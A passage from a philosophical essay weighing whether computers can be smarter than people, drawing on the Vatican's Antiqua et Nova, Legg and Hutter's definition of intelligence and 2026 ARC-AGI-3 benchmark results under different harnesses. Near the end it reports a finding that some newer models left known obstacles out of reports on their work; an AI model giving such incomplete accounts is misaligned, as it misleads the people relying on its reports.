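*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments, grants that AI can produce texts and images with a speed and skill that often match or exceed people's. But it says these systems have "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think." It objects that AI researchers judge a system by whether its responses are appropriate, regardless of how it produces them, and then use "intelligence" as if the word meant the same thing for people and machines.

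Following Aquinas, the Vatican describes two sides of human intelligence. Through intellect, a person grasps a truth inwardly. Through reason, they move step by step towards a conclusion, relying on what they have already grasped. Someone writing a proof has to see that one line follows from another as well as put the lines in the right order. On this account, a machine could produce every line of a proof without the insight that makes the lines an argument. This is a serious reason to deny that intelligence is only performance, and it explains why an Aristotelian would not be impressed by a machine that proved more theorems than any mathematician.

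The note adds that human intelligence develops through a body and relationships, and that people can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. It calls AI's capacities "incomparable" with the human ability to grasp reality. Taken strictly, this means that neither a computer nor a person can be smarter than the other.

Several of the note's claims are also limited to the present. Its claim that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment leaves open whether a later system might. Its remarks about experience concern devices that work "solely with data", so a robot that learned by acting in the world would need a separate argument.

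The Vatican also has the moral worry that if people come to think of intelligence as useful performance, they may value one another by the work they can do, and so undervalue an unconscious patient or a frail old man. The worry is reasonable, but it does not support step 4, because a woman can admit that a machine is better than her at mathematics without thinking that it matters more than she does.

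The word "smarter" may offer an argument for step 4. Anything hotter than a stove must have a temperature, so perhaps anything smarter than a person must have some intelligence. Noë seems to have relied on this principle in 2014 when he dismissed the idea of machines smarter than people because no machine was smart at all. The principle is sound, but it doesn't determine which scale to use. Any agent that interacts with Legg and Hutter's environments has a score on their scale, whether or not it thinks. The principle supports step 4 only if "smart" already refers to a degree of thought.

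### What the results of 2026 measure

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize released in 2026, comes closer than most tests to measuring the ability that Legg and Hutter described. It puts a system into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, a model OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With another harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

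News sites compared the higher figure with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it made this comparison itself, and points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like change was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large. The harness made a difference for Sol as well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while Sol solved all six with OpenAI's own harness.

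In Legg and Hutter's terms, the same model with a different harness is a different agent, because it chooses its actions from a different record of what has happened. Neither score is the model's true intelligence. A person who could remember a puzzle only through her notes would probably do worse too, but nobody would say that losing her memory had made her less intelligent, at least if she got it back afterwards.

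ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. With the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. So Astra learned these games from less experience than a typical successful player needed, but the test did not compare it with the best players. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says it is not claiming that Astra has this ability.

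In November TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor was the first model to reach 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and that users were complaining of failures. The last tenth of a point matters much less than the gap between the two harnesses. The new model was less consistent on professional work. According to OpenAI's figures in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it answered 62.5 per cent of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, so it got more than a third wrong at least once.

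Different measures also put different models first. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Fable 5.2 eighth in Arena's general ranking for the last full week of November, 25 points behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Such a gap usually means that voters would prefer Gemini's answer about 54 per cent of the time. IT之家 warns that the ranking reflects users' preferences and not absolute ability. If the order of two computers depends on the measure, the order of a computer and a person probably does too.

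### Three meanings of "smarter"

People who call a machine smarter than a human may mean that it performs better, understands more deeply or has better judgement. The table shows how well the argument works for each meaning, assuming steps 1 and 2 are true.

| Meaning of "smarter" | Is step 4 true? | What follows about computers |
|---|---|---|
| Performs better at intellectual tasks | Not by definition | They do not think, but they may still perform better than people |
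| Understands more deeply | Yes | None understands more than a person, because none understands anything |
| Has better judgement | Only if judgement includes more than making good decisions | None judges in the fuller sense, but a computer's decisions may still be better |

The argument is least useful for judging how well machines can perform. A pocket calculator is better at long division than nearly everyone, and defenders of the argument do not conclude that it thinks. They could claim that machines without thoughts will always fall short somewhere, but they would then have to say where and wait to see whether they were right. If a machine designed better medicines than any chemist, the medicines would be better whether the machine's internal states had meanings of their own or only derived ones.

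Step 4 is much more plausible for understanding. Two doctors might prescribe the same drug, one because she knows how it works and the other because he has memorised a table of doses. If a patient's condition is not in the table, only she can work out what to do. Part of understanding is therefore the ability to deal with new cases, which a test can measure. Astra did something similar in the puzzle games, where, according to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar mechanics into logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves.

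A defender will answer that the shorthand is about the game only because people read it that way, or because engineers gave Astra the job of winning. This returns the dispute to step 2. If the defender is right, no computer understands anything, so no computer understands more than a person. But that would also be true of a computer that handled every new case better than every doctor, so it wouldn't help a patient decide which of them to consult.

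Judgement includes weighing conflicting reasons, knowing when to stop, and telling people what they need to know. Much of this shows in what someone does, so a machine could have more or less of it in the performance sense. Judgement can also differ from skill at tests. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An employee who did that would show poor judgement, or worse, however good she was at puzzles. Engineers may correct the fault, and they would not need to give the model thoughts to do so.

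But people also use "judgement" for deciding what is worth doing and taking responsibility for that decision. The Vatican quotes Pope Francis's remark that a machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", whereas human beings are capable of deciding in their hearts. It adds that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that people have assigned to them, even when nobody can reconstruct how they do so. Final causes do bear on step 4 in this sense of judgement. In Legg and Hutter's formula the environment supplies the rewards, so an agent can get the highest possible score without evaluating whether they are worth having. If better judgement means choosing better ends as one's own, a system whose ends are all imposed cannot have it.

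Even then, a machine might give better advice about ends than any person could. Suppose a woman asks one whether to leave her job. It asks about things she had not considered, correctly predicts what she would come to regret, and recommends a course she is glad of ten years later. She might reasonably say that it judged better than she would have. An Aristotelian would say that the ends were hers throughout, and that the machine served them well.
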